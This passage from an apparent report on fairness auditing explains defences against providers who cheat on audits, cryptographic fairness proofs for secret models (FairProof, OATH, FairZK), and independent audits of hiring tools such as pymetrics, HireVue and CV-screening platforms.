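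Planning the queries together was not always better. Five traits have 32 possible combinations, and dividing the queries equally among them left too few for the largest ones. On one dataset, the average error rose when a fifth auditor joined. Auditors who worked separately and shared their results kept improving.

Hospitals or employers often can't share their audit queries, because they contain personal records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) proposes sharing only counts. Each auditor reports how many people it submitted from each group and how many of them received a favourable decision. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between groups as a single audit of everyone, but averaging the auditors' separate estimates would not, because each auditor may see a different mix of people.

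Pooling introduces a new risk, since an auditor might secretly work for the provider and report false counts. The usual defence is to discard reports far from the majority, but this also discards reports from honest auditors who serve unusual populations. Biswas and colleagues instead divide the audit into rounds and compare each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. If a report differs from the auditor's own record by $S$ standard deviations, its weight falls to $1/(1+S)^2$. A report three standard deviations away counts for one-sixteenth as much as one that matches the record exactly.

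In a simulation, 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones examined language models that guessed people's occupations unfairly. Without a defence, the pooled audit wrongly passed a model as fair in 97% of runs. Taking the median of the auditors' rates reduced this to 24%, and the new method reduced it to 3%. The remaining errors all came from the model closest to the limit, which passed in 9% of its runs. The simulation assumed that the dishonest auditors did not coordinate and that the provider answered the honest auditors truthfully. Because of the second assumption, pooling can supplement verification queries but not replace them.

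### What a finite audit can certify

Even if every audited answer is genuine, the provider may change its model the next day. To address this, Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced the manipulation-proof audit in *Active Fairness Auditing*. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate, within a stated margin, for every model the provider could switch to that gives the same answers to the audit queries. The auditor could detect any other switch by repeating the queries.

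Simple models can make this standard achievable, because each answer limits what the model can do elsewhere. Large models are more flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries protects better than random sampling. They see this as a reason to give regulators more than black-box access.

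Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much the gap could grow after an audit. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, namely those rejected in the favoured group and those selected in the other. Let $B$ be the number of people the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. A provider with a completely flexible model can always increase the gap by at least

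$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

provided that $N$ is larger than $B$. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 500 from each group, and the model selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other. Then $N$ is $250+200=450$. If the auditor checks 100 people, the gap can still grow by $(450-100)/500=0.70$, from 0.10 to 0.80. This is true even if the auditor chooses the best possible 100 people to check.

The auditor chose those 100 people only to block later changes, so they would give a misleading picture of the model at the time of the audit. If the sample must also be balanced and estimate the current gap to within 0.05, the possible increase rises to about 0.79. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore has to trade accuracy in measuring the current model against protection from later changes.

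These results describe the worst case. Verma and colleagues found that, for logistic regression and a small neural network, the gap could grow much less than the formula allows. On the reoffending data, checking more than about 50 people left a logistic regression model very little room to change.

The bound also applies only to a single audit. By Lehr's rule, fewer than ten new applicants per group would usually reveal a gap of 0.80, as long as the auditor sees the decisions those applicants really received. So repeated audits on fresh cases are a strong defence against large changes. Zero-knowledge proofs about secret models offer another way to tie later decisions to the audited version.

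### Careless or dishonest providers

Most providers may be careless rather than dishonest, which could make defences against a determined cheat seem excessive. Some evidence fits this view. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook gave researchers data containing errors, which undermined published studies, and that its algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation. Both could have happened without any intent to deceive. However, all the incidents they list involve social media companies, not hiring or credit vendors.

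Carelessness can also create the same three gaps. A provider might connect the audit interface to last year's model, forget a filter that real applications pass through, or export records with one region missing. Verification queries are well suited to finding these mistakes because a careless provider isn't trying to hide them. If an outdated model gives different answers for 10% of inputs, 20 verification queries have about an 88% chance of revealing the problem, the same chance as for 40 deliberately altered answers.

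Low-effort checks are therefore worthwhile however common dishonesty is. An auditor can include some verification queries in every audit and compare a sample of the answers with what users received. The oblivious audit is harder to justify routinely, because it mainly adds protection against a provider that tailors its answers to the audit. It makes more sense when a regulator can require cooperation and passing is worth a lot of money.

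A mismatch does not show whether the provider is concealing something or has made an honest mistake. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues judge separately whether the system is unfair and whether its answers are inconsistent, because the law may treat discrimination and concealment differently. An auditor who finds an inconsistency should ask the provider to explain it, then repeat the test with new queries. If the provider has corrected an honest mistake, the new answers should match.

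## Cryptographic proofs that a secret model meets a fairness test

Verification queries and oblivious audits make it harder for a provider to falsify answers, but they cannot show that every answer came from the audited model, or that the provider will still use that model next month. Giving the auditor the model would help, but providers often refuse, citing trade secrecy. A provider can instead use two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, to prove that its model passes a fairness test while keeping the model secret.

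### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment, which fixes the provider's answers in an oblivious audit, can also fix an entire model. To make one, the provider can combine the model's parameters with a long random number and put the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The provider then publishes the string and keeps the parameters and random number secret.

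A commitment must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the model from the string, and *binding*, meaning that the provider cannot find a second model that matches the same string. Hiding requires the random number. Without it, a rival who suspected that a small model used certain weights could hash those weights and compare the strings.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the balls differ, without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would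 be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

This game has the three properties that cryptographers require:

- **Completeness:** an honest person can always prove a true statement. Ana can see the colours, so she never makes a mistake.
- **Soundness:** a cheat almost never succeeds in proving a false statement.
- **Zero knowledge:** the other side learns only that the statement is true. Ana's friend already knew whether he had swapped the balls.

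Proofs about models also use random checks. In many systems, the provider expresses the model's calculations as polynomials, and the verifier tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier chooses from $2^{64}$ points, a false calculation has less than a 1 in $10^{16}$ chance of passing. The provider masks the values with random numbers so that the test reveals nothing about the weights.

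Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more computing than doing it. Designers reduce the work by letting the provider find an answer privately and prove that it is correct without proving how it was found. For example, to show that 9 is the largest number in a hidden list, the provider proves that 9 is on the list and that subtracting any entry from 9 never gives a negative number.

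### Certifying a credit model

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how these tools fit together in an audit. For a lender, a certification could go like this:

1. The lender commits to its credit model and publishes the commitment.
2. The auditor supplies the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and sets a limit of 0.10 on the demographic parity gap.
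3. The lender runs the model on all 2,000 records. It proves that the committed model made these decisions and that the gap is within the limit.
4. The auditor checks the proof and signs the commitment.
5. Whenever a customer applies for a loan, the lender sends the decision with a proof that the committed model made it from that customer's data.

Suppose the model approves 620 of the men and 540 of the women. The lender keeps a hidden running total for each group, adds one for each approval, and proves that it counted correctly. At the end, it proves that the two approval rates differ by no more than 0.10. The auditor does not learn that the gap is 0.08, or which people the model approved. The method can be public, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. The auditor usually learns the model's general design, such as the number and size of its layers, but not its weights.

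Even one false answer would almost certainly make the proof fail, whereas verification queries will probably miss one or two. The customer proofs in the last step deal with changes after the audit, because a lender that switched to another model could not produce valid proofs for the new decisions.

### Three different statements about fairness

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate that measures individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive the same decision. The certificate gives a distance, $\epsilon$. Anyone whose other details are within that distance of the customer's would get the same decision, whatever their sex or other protected trait. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the lender measures its inputs in standard deviations, changing a customer's sex and moving her income by half a standard deviation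 would not change her decision.

To calculate $\epsilon$, FairProof sets the protected trait to each possible value in turn and measures how far the customer is from the nearest point where the decision flips. It reports the smallest of these distances, or a slightly lower figure that takes less computation to prove. The neural networks it covers divide all possible customers into flat-sided regions, and FairProof searches outwards from the customer's region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the researchers tested only networks with two tiny hidden layers. The largest network had eight neurons in one hidden layer and two in the other.

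A low $\epsilon$ on the certificate does not prove that the model uses sex. Even a model that ignores sex gives a low $\epsilon$ to a customer near the cut-off, because a small change in income would flip the decision. Disparate impact can also occur when $\epsilon$ is high, for the same reason that name-swapping tests can miss it.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures group fairness and checks it on the decisions that customers actually receive. The provider commits to a model and proves that the gap between groups is small on a set of test records. Each customer then signs their application, the provider signs its decision, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of both. The hash keeps the contents secret but would expose any later change to them. This exchange takes about 0.23 seconds because the customer does not have to wait for a zero-knowledge proof.

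Later, the provider proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor also draws a random sample from each group. For these cases, the provider has to prove that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash. A provider that wants to move the measured gap by $x$ has to falsify at least a share $x/2$ of one group's records. With $v$ checks per group, the auditor's chance of catching it is therefore at least

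$$1-\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)^{v}$$

Franzese and colleagues suggest 7,600 checks, or 3,800 per group. With that many checks, a provider that moved the gap by 0.01 would escape detection about five times in a billion, and one that moved it by 0.0025 would escape detection at most 0.9% of the time. As with verification queries, only the share of false records matters, so the auditor needs the same number of checks for ten thousand customers as for a million.

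OATH requires data on each customer's group, which would be a problem for a company like pymetrics, where most applicants had no race on record. It also reduces the gap between groups by giving each one its own score cut-off, which in the US would risk a disparate treatment claim. A provider whose model passes with a single cut-off could still use the rest of the protocol. Because the final check uses real decisions, it can reveal an unfair model only after the model has affected people.

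A third approach needs no individual records at all. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, calculate a fairness score from the model's weights and a few statistics about the population. For logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, the formula is

$$\text{fairness score} = \frac{1}{4}\left|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\right| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

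Here $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that input, and $\Delta_i$ is the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. The result is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average model scores. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar calculation layer by layer for neural networks.

The limit is usually too high to guarantee anything. Suppose a model gives income a weight of 2 and debt a weight of −1. The groups' averages differ by 0.3 for income and −0.1 for debt, and nobody is more than 3 from their group's average on either. The first part of the formula is 0.175 and the second is 4.5, for a total of about 4.7, but the gap can never be larger than 1. The second part is so large because it allows for everybody being as far from their group's average as the most extreme person.

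All 18 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had fairness scores above 1. The scores ranged from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regression and from about 10 to 2,022 for neural networks, while the actual gaps were all 0.25 or less. The researchers therefore suggest that an auditor could either adjust a score for the number and size of the model's layers, which would put different designs on one scale, or compare it with reference scores from public models of the same design. Within each set of three models, those with lower scores had smaller gaps, but the scores sometimes differed only slightly. On one income dataset, the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007 between two networks, while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

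Average model scores can also hide a difference in decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in a second group scores 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 would approve everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

### Model size, cost and use

| System | What the provider proves | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | How far one customer's details could change, with any value of the protected trait, before the decision flips | About 130 parameters | About 1 to 4 minutes per customer |
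| OATH | The gap across real decisions is within a limit | 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | For a million customers, about 83 minutes with logistic regression, or 115 days with the largest model |
| FairZK | A fairness score follows from the weights and population statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds, once per model |

The OATH time for logistic regression leaves out the 0.23 seconds per customer, while the time for the largest model includes it. Franzese and colleagues estimated the largest model's time from the speed of an existing proof system and did not run the model. FairZK's 343 seconds was measured on one processor core of a laptop. The proof is 1.2 gigabytes and takes about 16 seconds to check. It does not include the customer proofs, which the provider would have to produce separately.

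Many traditional credit models are small, often logistic regressions with a few dozen inputs, so these proofs are quick. Zhang and colleagues trained one on a German credit dataset with 57 inputs, and FairZK produced its proof in six milliseconds. Proving the actual gap is also practical for a model of this kind. On the income dataset, Zhang and colleagues took 5.4 seconds to prove a logistic regression's decisions about all 45,222 people. An auditor of a small credit model would therefore gain little from FairZK's looser score. FairZK saves the most time on large neural networks, but its score is also least informative for them.

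The type of model may be a bigger obstacle than its size. Some lenders use large collections of decision trees, which neither FairProof nor FairZK covers. OATH can work with any model that produces a score, but only if someone has designed a way to prove that model's individual decisions. Luck and colleagues describe such a method for decision trees.

Such proofs are much harder to produce for language models. Zhang and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that can prove one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model in 15 minutes on graphics processors. That model is about 280 times the size of FairZK's largest. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, each language model answered 48,048 queries. At 15 minutes per answer, proving all of one model's answers would take about 500 days unless the provider divided the work among many machines.

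Proofs about individual customers are becoming faster. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) presents PANDA, which can prove that small changes to one input will not change a model's decision. FairProof's certificate is based on the same kind of test. PANDA handled a network with more than 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and the verifier needed ten seconds to check the proof. PANDA calculates upper and lower limits for each layer of the network instead of searching region by region, so the work grows much more slowly with the number of neurons. These limits can be too cautious, so PANDA may fail to certify a decision that would in fact stay the same.

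The published tests of FairProof, OATH and FairZK used public research datasets rather than a lender's or employer's live system, but companies have taken part in the research. Franzese did the work on OATH during an internship at Brave, which makes a web browser, and two of Luck's collaborators are at J.P. Morgan. Franzese and colleagues judged in 2024 that earlier fairness proofs were unfit for deployment because they covered only one stage of a model's use, worked with few types of model, or kept customers waiting too long.

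### Why the test data must be fresh

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, because a provider that knows the audit data in advance can pass with a model that behaves very differently on new data. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but a proof about 2,000 known records covers only those records. The six did not include FairProof, which does not use a shared test set, or OATH, which also checks the decisions real customers receive. The review did not cover FairZK.

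Luck and colleagues propose a fix with three steps that must happen in order. The provider first commits to its model. The auditor then draws a random sample from the population the model will serve and sends it to the provider. Finally, the provider proves that the committed model passes the test on that sample.

This works because the provider commits to its model before the auditor chooses the sample, so it cannot fit the model to the people chosen or change it afterwards. The sample is therefore independent of the model, and the auditor can use ordinary statistics to draw conclusions about the whole population. The auditor does not need to hide the sample with private information retrieval, as in an oblivious audit, because the provider can no longer exploit knowing who is in it.

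A random sample still differs somewhat from the population, so the auditor has to allow a margin. If the limit on the gap is 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the auditor passes any model whose measured gap is at most 0.12. A model whose true gap is within the limit will almost always pass, and one whose true gap is above 0.14 will almost always fail. Models in between could pass or fail.

Luck and colleagues calculate the sample size from a standard inequality. For a gap between two groups of $n$ people each, with a margin of $m$, the inequality limits the chance that the measured gap is wrong by more than the margin:

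$$P(\text{error greater than } m) \le 2e^{-nm^2}$$

To keep this chance below one in a thousand with a margin of 0.02, the auditor needs about 19,000 people in each group. With a margin of 0.05, about 3,000 per group are enough, but passing the test then guarantees only that the true gap is no more than 0.20. Measuring accuracy takes fewer people because there is only one rate to estimate. Luck and colleagues find that 10,000 records are enough for a margin of 0.02.

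Proving decisions about 38,000 people would take about five seconds at the speed Zhang and colleagues achieved with logistic regression. Finding 38,000 suitable people would be much harder. The auditor cannot use a public dataset, since the provider may already have it, and cannot reuse a sample that an earlier audit revealed. If a provider fails and commits to a new model, the auditor needs new people for the next attempt.

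Luck and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid collecting a new sample for every audit. The auditor could keep the sample hidden even during the test by using secure multiparty computation, a further cryptographic technique, but this would require more computation. Or the auditor could keep checking decisions about real customers, as OATH does. This provides a constant supply of new cases, but the auditor finds out about a problem later.

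The same three steps can make some existing schemes safe without new cryptography. Luck and colleagues say their repair fits directly into two schemes for proving accuracy, one for decision trees and one for image-recognition networks. The repair does not help with properties that no test sample can measure, such as whether the provider protected people's privacy while training the model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

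A proof cannot show whether the auditor chose the right fairness measure. The owner of a perfect predictor, for example, could prove equal error rates across groups but might still fail a test based on selection rates. A provider that can choose the measure will probably pick one its model already passes, so someone else should set the standard before the provider commits.

The proof also covers only the groups the auditor named, so it can miss the combinations of traits that Kearns and colleagues searched for. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns only the answer to a question written in advance, whereas someone who inspects the model directly might notice an unexpected input or an odd pattern in the weights and investigate. Hiring an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may therefore reveal more, but the provider has to trust the auditor with its model, and the public has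 to trust the auditor's report.

Another open question is whether the sample represents the people who will apply. An auditor could draw a random sample of a country's adults and still learn little about a lender whose customers are mostly young and live in cities. The sample can also go out of date if the lender starts advertising to a new group of customers. The model would stay the same and the customer proofs would remain valid, but the gap between groups might change.

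Finally, the proof does not check whether the inputs are accurate. OATH assumes that customers tell the truth because lying to a lender carries legal penalties. But errors may come from other sources. If the software that reads CVs garbles foreign qualifications before the model sees them, the provider can prove, without cheating, that the model scored the garbled version correctly. In lending, much of the data comes from credit bureaus. A bureau could sign each record so that the lender could prove it had not altered anything, but the signature would not correct a mistake in the bureau's files. To find such a mistake, the customer would need to see the inputs as well as the proof.

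## What independent audits of hiring systems have found

Independent auditors of hiring systems have mostly read a vendor's code, analysed its records or sent it test CVs, all of which are simpler than cryptographic proofs. Pymetrics has had more outside scrutiny than most vendors, and the two main studies of it seem to conflict. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's code in 2020 and concluded that its bias tests worked as described. Bommasani and colleagues later analysed four years of its recommendations and found racial disparities in many individual jobs. Both findings can be correct, because the first team checked how pymetrics built its models and the second checked what happened to applicants.

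### The 2021 audit of pymetrics' code

Pymetrics paid for the first audit through a grant that the university received before the auditors delivered their findings. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company tested each new model. A data scientist ran the model on the records of more than 10,000 people who had already played the company's games and reported their race and sex, with each group equally represented. The model passed if it met the four-fifths rule both when it recommended the top half of players and when it recommended the top 30%. If no model passed, pymetrics did not deploy one.

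The auditors received eight notebooks, the files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. One was a blank template and seven came from completed client projects. Pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months. Only one of the eight notebooks came with the data used to train and test its model, and the auditors spent most of their time on that notebook.

The auditors found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. In the part of the audit closest to red teaming, they tried to get a biased model past the test. They imagined a client that supplied manipulated data, for example by having one employee play the games 50 times and inventing performance records for 50 people. None of their attempts succeeded. The software either removed the bias or could not find a model that met the impact ratio rule,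 in which case the project could not go ahead.

The process was weakest where it depended on people, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model anyway. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard. They also found that the company's method of filling in missing game results affected some groups more than others, but not enough to change the outcome of the bias tests. In their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit", subject to several limits.

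The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of traits, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or check the company's annual tests of its deployed models, which used data from real applicants. The audit therefore showed that a new model had to pass a bias test on past players, but it did not show how the model treated the people who later applied for the job.

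### Real applicants, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues had data on real applicants, which the earlier auditors lacked. The pooled figures passed the four-fifths rule. The researchers then repeated the test for each position with enough applicants who reported their race, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
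| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to about a tenth of the positions, because some positions drew far more applicants than others. The shortfall in recommendations was larger for Asian applicants because many more of them applied. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, and six against Hispanic applicants.

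The disparities also varied by type of work. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, but only 2 of 64 sales positions. They found adverse impact by sex much less often, against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

Combining race and sex produced higher figures. Almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The 2021 auditors had agreed not to look for adverse impact on such combined groups. Part of the increase is probably due to splitting each race by sex, which creates more groups. The highest rate among many groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few, and this lowers the other groups' ratios to it.

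The count of 82 positions is imprecise because the significance test shows whether a gap exists, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. A position with a true ratio of 0.83 could have a measured ratio of 0.78 by chance and still count as adverse impact if the gap was statistically significant. A position with a true ratio of 0.77 could also measure above 0.8 by chance and be missed.

Neither study establishes why models that passed a bias test before launch later failed among real applicants. One likely reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the past players on whom pymetrics tested the model. A model might narrowly pass on a mixed group from around the world and fail among, say, applicants for engineering jobs in one city. The cut-offs also differed. The researchers counted every score below 0.5 as a rejection, while the tests before launch used fixed shares of players.

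Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested another explanation in an interview for Smith's *Q&A* (2026). She guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and people who have been poor may take fewer risks than people who haven't. Bana added that the employees whose play trained the models probably weren't very diverse. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either idea.

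The results also don't show whether pymetrics was more or less biased than human recruiters. Kline and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the jobs in their correspondence test discriminated against Black applicants. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 10.6% for pymetrics, because their test made the applicants equally qualified on average, while the pymetrics figure may include real differences in how well people suited a job.

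### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
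| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 for White applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each position has a large, statistically significant disparity (z above 4), but the pooled figures look perfectly equal. The high rate for warehouse jobs doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted to work in finance.

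Complete reversals like this cannot explain much of the pymetrics result, because so few positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. A simpler explanation is that most positions had smaller disparities, or none that the researchers could detect, and averaging them with the worst 82 produced a ratio that passed.

Pooling positions can also mislead when every position disadvantages the same group. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one position, and 40% and 30% for a more selective one. The impact ratio is 0.75 for both. Now suppose 300 Black and 100 White applicants apply for the first position, and 100 Black and 300 White applicants apply for the second. Overall, the tool recommends 210 of 400 Black applicants (52.5%) and 200 of 400 White applicants (50%). Black applicants appear to do slightly better even though the tool favours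 White applicants for each position, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Pooling data across positions can also overstate a disparity. If selection rates are equal across groups within each of two positions, but one group applies mostly to the more selective position, the pooled figures will show a disparity that exists in neither one. An auditor therefore cannot assume that pooling always errs in the same direction.

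Many positions have too few applicants to test separately. Bommasani and colleagues could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Pooling positions that use the same model and attract similar applicants might be a reasonable compromise. Pooling a vendor's entire business is harder to defend, because US guidelines call for each job to be assessed separately. Bommasani and colleagues call such pooling an improper or at least incomplete reading of those guidelines, although official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to allow it.

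### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, the same people may be rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where pymetrics recommends against an applicant for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance alone. As a baseline, the researchers used how often this would happen if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent of one another. In effect, they compared one person's results at three firms with the results of three different people, one at each firm.

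The baseline depends heavily on the rejection rates. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, then $0.418^4$, or about 3%, of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four by chance. For ten positions, the figure would be about 0.02%, but it would be 2.8% if each position rejected 70%. The researchers therefore used the rates of the positions that people had applied to. The observed rate of systemic rejection was still significantly higher than the baseline, whatever the number of applications.

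One cause is that pymetrics stores the results of its games and reuses them for up to 330 days. A person who applies to several employers in that time is usually judged on the same recorded play each time, though often by a different model. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one company used, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by the others using that model.

The most striking case affected only about 21 people, or 4% of the 522 who applied to exactly ten positions. More than 84% of applicants applied to just one pymetrics position, and the study had no data on the outcomes of any applications they made to employers that used other vendors.

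Repeated rejection can also be fair. Skilled recruiters who agreed about which applicants were weak would reject the same people more often than the baseline predicts. To show that the pattern is unusual, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same calculation to data from the correspondence test by Kline and colleagues, which the baseline fitted well. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented CVs to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more in ability, so some of the difference between the two datasets may come from the applicants rather than the vendor.

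The researchers also asked pymetrics to run its models on a random sample of applicants, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications to a realistic range of positions. Applicants needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This suggests that most people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere would eventually have been recommended, but only if they had applied much more widely. A recommendation also only put them in front of a recruiter.

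### What the pymetrics data leave out

The largest gap is missing information about race. Pymetrics told the 2021 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but only about 40% of the applicants in the later dataset had their race recorded. Employers could bar pymetrics from collecting this information, which may explain part of the difference.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount adverse impact, because they could not test positions with few known cases and did not count affected applicants whose race was unknown. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios for individual positions could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race played the games differently from those who did not.

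The dataset is also international. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half had no country on record, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a useful common measure, but US employment law would not cover all 82 positions.

The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job or how accurately the models predicted it. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative, or whom the employers hired. Their findings are therefore strong evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact case but little evidence for the later ones. The data end in 2022 and cover one vendor, which assesses applicants with games, so the results may not apply to tools that read CVs.

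Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported that Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment. In *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for clients, pymetrics says that the auditing firm BABL AI checks its assessment every year under New York City's law, and that this ensures its tools are legally compliant. Compliance with that law would not settle whether the tools are biased, since an audit of pooled data could pass even if individual positions failed.

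### The dispute over HireVue's audit

HireVue sells video interviews and other assessments. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms, according to Bommasani and colleagues. HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias.

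The audit examined one use of HireVue's products, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it did not support a general conclusion about HireVue's assessments. The audit did not cover the products that had drawn the most criticism, including those that analysed applicants' faces. HireVue said at the time of the announcement that it had stopped using facial analysis.

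Engler objected mainly to how HireVue presented the audit. A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead employers if the announcement suggests that it covered more. The 2021 pymetrics report could have been misread in the same way, but it gave its verdict alongside a list of what the auditors had not examined.

### Tests of two CV-screening platforms

The audits of pymetrics and HireVue needed the vendor's cooperation. Privacy International, a London campaign group, instead signed up for free trials of two platforms as an ordinary employer. Its *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of Manatal, which helps recruiters track and rank applicants, and Talenteria, which scores CVs and conducts video interviews.

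According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), testers created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members served as applicants, one for each role. Each submitted the same CV to all ten advertisements, then ten times to a single advertisement. They repeated the first test with CVs that ChatGPT wrote from their real work history and the advertisement text.

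Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. The testers had set it to automatically reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10 and to send those who scored between 6 and 9 to an interview, so even a small random change near the cut-off could decide the outcome.

The platforms also tended to give the ChatGPT CVs higher scores, even though these left out the names of previous employers and universities. The reason for this is less clear, because ChatGPT had copied language from the advertisements, while the staff members' own CVs were basic lists of education and experience. The higher scores may simply reflect matching words, in which case a person who copied the same phrases would have gained the same advantage. A third set of CVs, tailored to the job by hand, could have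 tested this.

Talenteria (2026) largely accepted this point in its reply, saying that a heavily tailored CV may score higher because it contains more matching terms. It denied deliberately favouring AI-written CVs. The company acknowledged that scores may vary somewhat but noted that human reviewers are also inconsistent. It said employers should not rely only on its scores and that recruiters could now override them.

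Privacy International did not vary the applicants' race, sex or any other protected trait, so its tests did not directly measure bias between groups. A tool that gives random scores may be unreliable but treat every group equally. Scoring ChatGPT's writing higher could disadvantage a group whose members use chatbots less often, but Privacy International did not test for that.

The inconsistency matters to anyone testing these platforms for bias. If a tool accepts the same CV 70% of the time, at random, two identical copies will receive different decisions 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). A tester who changes the name on one copy and gets a different result has learned very little. The tester should submit many copies under each name and compare the acceptance rates. By the paired version of Lehr's rule, detecting a gap of two percentage points in acceptance rates would take about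 8,400 pairs with this tool, compared with about 1,150 for the much more consistent GPT-3.5-turbo.

Results for such platforms can also go out of date quickly. Privacy International ran its tests in January and February 2026, when Talenteria used OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models. By the time Talenteria replied, it had moved to the GPT-5 family and changed how it chose scoring criteria. The company said it releases a new version about once a month, so the results of an annual audit could be about eleven versions out of date before the next audit.

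### Which applicants language models favour

Many screening tools now use general-purpose language models, which researchers can audit directly with correspondence tests. In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on the Texas teaching applications described earlier. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. Differences by race were smaller in Mistral's models.

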